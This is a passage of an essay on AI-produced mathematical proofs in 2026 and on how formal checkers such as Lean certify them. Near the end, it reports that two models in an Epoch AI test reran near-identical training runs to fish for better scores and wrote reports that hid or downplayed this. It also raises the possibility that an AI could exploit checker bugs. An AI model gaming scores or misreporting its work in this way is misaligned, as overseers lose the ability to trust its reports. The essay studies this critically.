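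Mathematicians later worked out a geometric explanation. Tao's version starts by multiplying a linear expression, which has one root, by a quadratic, which has two. The product is a cubic with three roots. Any of a typical cubic's three roots can be assigned to the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same product. But a small change in the factors moves the roots only slightly, so nearby pairs can't have the same product. The difficult part is restricting the pairs to a set equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows that this is possible but has no completely satisfying geometric reason for it.

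In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain that the AI did not explain its answer, and they consider the coefficients in the formulas still unexplained. Tao's construction produces those coefficients, apart from a simple change of variables, so less remains unexplained than they suggest, although people had to supply the explanation.

### Unique Games and matrix multiplication

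Checking a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture takes more than school algebra. The conjecture, proposed by the computer scientist Subhash Khot in 2002, concerns networks in which every point needs a colour and every link has a rule. For each colour at one end of a link, the rule allows exactly one colour at the other. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find, because one can try each colour at one point and follow the links from there. The conjecture says that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a network where 99% of the rules can hold at once from one where at most 1% can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

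OpenAI published an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, as one of 372 results it released that day. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports the first reactions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She found that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the standard ones in the field, and called it alien. She also found that the paper's citations were often irrelevant and that it was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI. She still suspects that a more natural proof exists. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) reports that three human experts hurried to publish a milestone result in the same area when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

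A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two n-by-n grids by the ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts that Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that takes about n^2.81, and that others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024. Many researchers expected that it could eventually reach 2, but OpenAI's model proved that the limit is exactly 9/4. With methods that approach this limit, doubling n for very large grids multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the ordinary method and 4 if the exponent were 2.

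One half of the proof gives the faster method, and human researchers have since found their own proofs of that half. The other half shows that no method can do better. If a better method existed, it could be used to shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating this would make the network smaller than the proof shows is possible, so a better method can't exist.

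According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed that this minimum size is also a discovery about ordinary circuits, which are built from simple yes-or-no switches. It implies that the number of switches needed to test a list has to grow faster than the list itself. Earlier results for problems of this kind had proved only that the number has to grow at least in proportion to the list. OpenAI's paper used the bound as a step towards the matrix result and didn't draw attention to it.

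### What the new ideas say about understanding

Many mathematicians saw originality in the AI proofs of 2026. One, from May, disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first autonomous AI result he found "exciting in itself" (Ars Technica, *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans*, 2026). According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the proof was innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and people substantially improved on the result within weeks.

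Anyone who thinks understanding consists of abilities should find this impressive. The code surprised a specialist who had worked on the problem for years, so it isn't similar to anything in the textbooks, even if the model assembled it from familiar parts. This counts against the sceptics' argument that models do well only on questions similar to their training examples.

A finished proof doesn't by itself show understanding, because a system may try many ideas and keep whichever survives checking, much as evolution produced the eye without understanding optics. But the search has to start from good candidates. Tao's count of the equations shows that random guessing would have been hopeless for the Jacobian conjecture, so the model must have had some way of separating promising directions from useless ones. In a human mathematician, that ability would count as a large part of understanding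 the subject.

Some of the other evidence against understanding is weaker than it looks. A few days after the Jacobian counterexample appeared, Cook asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the discovery (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample. Its training text presumably ended before the announcement, so it was like a mathematician who hadn't heard the news. The poor writing doesn't prove much either, since many good mathematicians write badly.

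Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea, common in philosophy, that understanding consists in grasping how things are connected. The model connected the bound to matrix multiplication, where it needed the bound, but it didn't mention the result about circuits or connect it to the decades of failed attempts to prove anything like it. Nobody had asked it to, so the omission doesn't prove that it couldn't. Zamir takes the omission as a sign that people still have to decide which questions matter. On an ability-based account, then, the models understand a good deal about proving theorems but have shown less sign of understanding why a theorem is worth proving. Judging them on a model-based account would require something like the tracing of 36 + 59, on a vastly larger scale.

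### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians don't have to settle any of this before they rely on the results. In a proof checker such as Lean, an author writes both the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a fairly small program called the kernel verifies that each step follows from the rules or from something already proved. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
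```

The symbol ∧ means "and". Let P be "it is raining" and Q be "it is cold". The statement, before the := sign, is that anyone with a proof h of "it is raining and it is cold" can prove "it is cold and it is raining". The proof, after the sign, takes the second half of h, which proves that it is cold, and then the first half, which proves that it is raining. The kernel accepts this because it requires a proof of Q followed by a proof of P. If the proof were ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, the kernel would reject it, because the proof of rain would be where the proof of cold should be.

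The kernel does this without using any information about weather or about who wrote the proof. It would give the same result for the same text whether it came from a professor, a language model or a program that types symbols at random. Schwartz trusted the invented court cases because they had names and docket numbers like those of real cases, but such details would not have affected a kernel's result.

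A strict checker also makes an unreliable model useful, because the certainty comes almost entirely from the checker. Suppose only one in 1,000 of a model's attempts at a theorem is right. After 3,000 attempts, there is a 95% chance that at least one is right, and if the checker never accepts a wrong proof, anything it accepts is correct. If the checker instead accepts 1% of the wrong attempts, 1,000 attempts will produce, on average, one correct proof and about ten wrong ones that pass, so an accepted proof has only about one chance in eleven of being right.

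An author's understanding of a subject doesn't guarantee a proof the way a machine check does. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls writing in 2019 about an attempted proof of a conjecture he had posed himself. The proof later turned out to contain a fallacy. An AI system proved the conjecture in November 2026. Later that month, Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. In the ironically titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) observed that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. Maier gives the example of three algebraic geometry papers that OpenAI hadn't formalised and withdrew in October because of a sign error.

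Kernels are programs and can have bugs. Aaronson notes that past bugs in Lean allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses to prove something false, though he sees no sign that any has. A system that makes millions of attempts and keeps whatever the kernel accepts might find a bug before it finds a valid proof.

A second, independently written checker makes it much less likely that a false proof will be accepted, because the proof would have to pass both. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt all 257,771 lines of the matrix proof and ran them through two kernels, one written in C++ and the other in Rust. Both accepted the proof. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the Jacobian counterexample in Isabelle, an entirely separate system from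 Lean, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

### What the checker leaves to people

A kernel establishes that a proof proves the formal statement, but people have to make sure that the statement means what they intended. A kernel would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7, since there are no such numbers and so no exceptions. Ordinary notation can also mislead. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. An author who forgets this may prove a theorem that looks right but doesn't mean what they intended.

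To spare people from searching hundreds of thousands of lines for such mistakes, OpenAI put the matrix theorem in a short separate file for use with a tool called Comparator. The tool checks that the long proof establishes exactly the statement in the short file and assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. People then only have to read the short file, including its definitions. Maier read it and found that the paper's theorem covers methods that use division, while the formal version allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication. This hardly matters for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division can't improve it, at least over infinite number systems such as the ordinary numbers. The formal proof also doesn't cover the minimum number of operations that the paper states for each size of grid.

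The result about circuits had a larger gap, because OpenAI had formalised it only for a special kind of network and had argued the step to ordinary circuits in prose. Go Check Yourself gives a formal proof of that step and constructs a circuit that performs the test for each list size. Without that construction, the theorem about the size of such circuits might have been true only because none existed, like the theorem about even primes.

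A certificate also doesn't show why a theorem is true. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied with the Riemann proof only when they can reconstruct its ideas themselves, which may take years. In the meantime, anyone can be sure of the theorem and build on it without understanding the proof. This is unusual for mathematicians, but engineers already use many theorems whose proofs they have never read.

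### Research reports without a checker

Most research has no equivalent of the kernel that checks proofs. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method of training language models. Each model got 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a recent method that human researchers had developed and the models hadn't seen. After an adjustment for speed, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable's technique brought no real improvement.

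Both models reported better results than their methods justified. When their ideas failed, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which can make even a useless method look effective. If such a method's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about one and a half points above average. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or were borrowed from earlier work. Owen and Bye say the reports weren't directly untrue, and they leave open whether the models were cheating or confused. Because the reports misled without being directly untrue, they are a good example of the paltering that Liang and colleagues found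 in the shopping assistant.

Models don't always inflate their results. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, describes a system built around Claude Opus 4.8 that investigated the questions behind two research papers. It had six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The system ran hundreds of experiments, noticed its own fabrications and didn't game its scores, but it settled on hypotheses too early and reviewed its own work too leniently. The original authors gave its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

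Lean's kernel rejects a proof that contains a false step, but a report on a useless training method can look perfectly good. To find out whether the method works, someone has to examine the records or repeat the experiments, and Epoch's experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Epoch's researchers discovered the fishing because they had the models' full transcripts. Someone with only the final reports would have seen a new method and an improved score.
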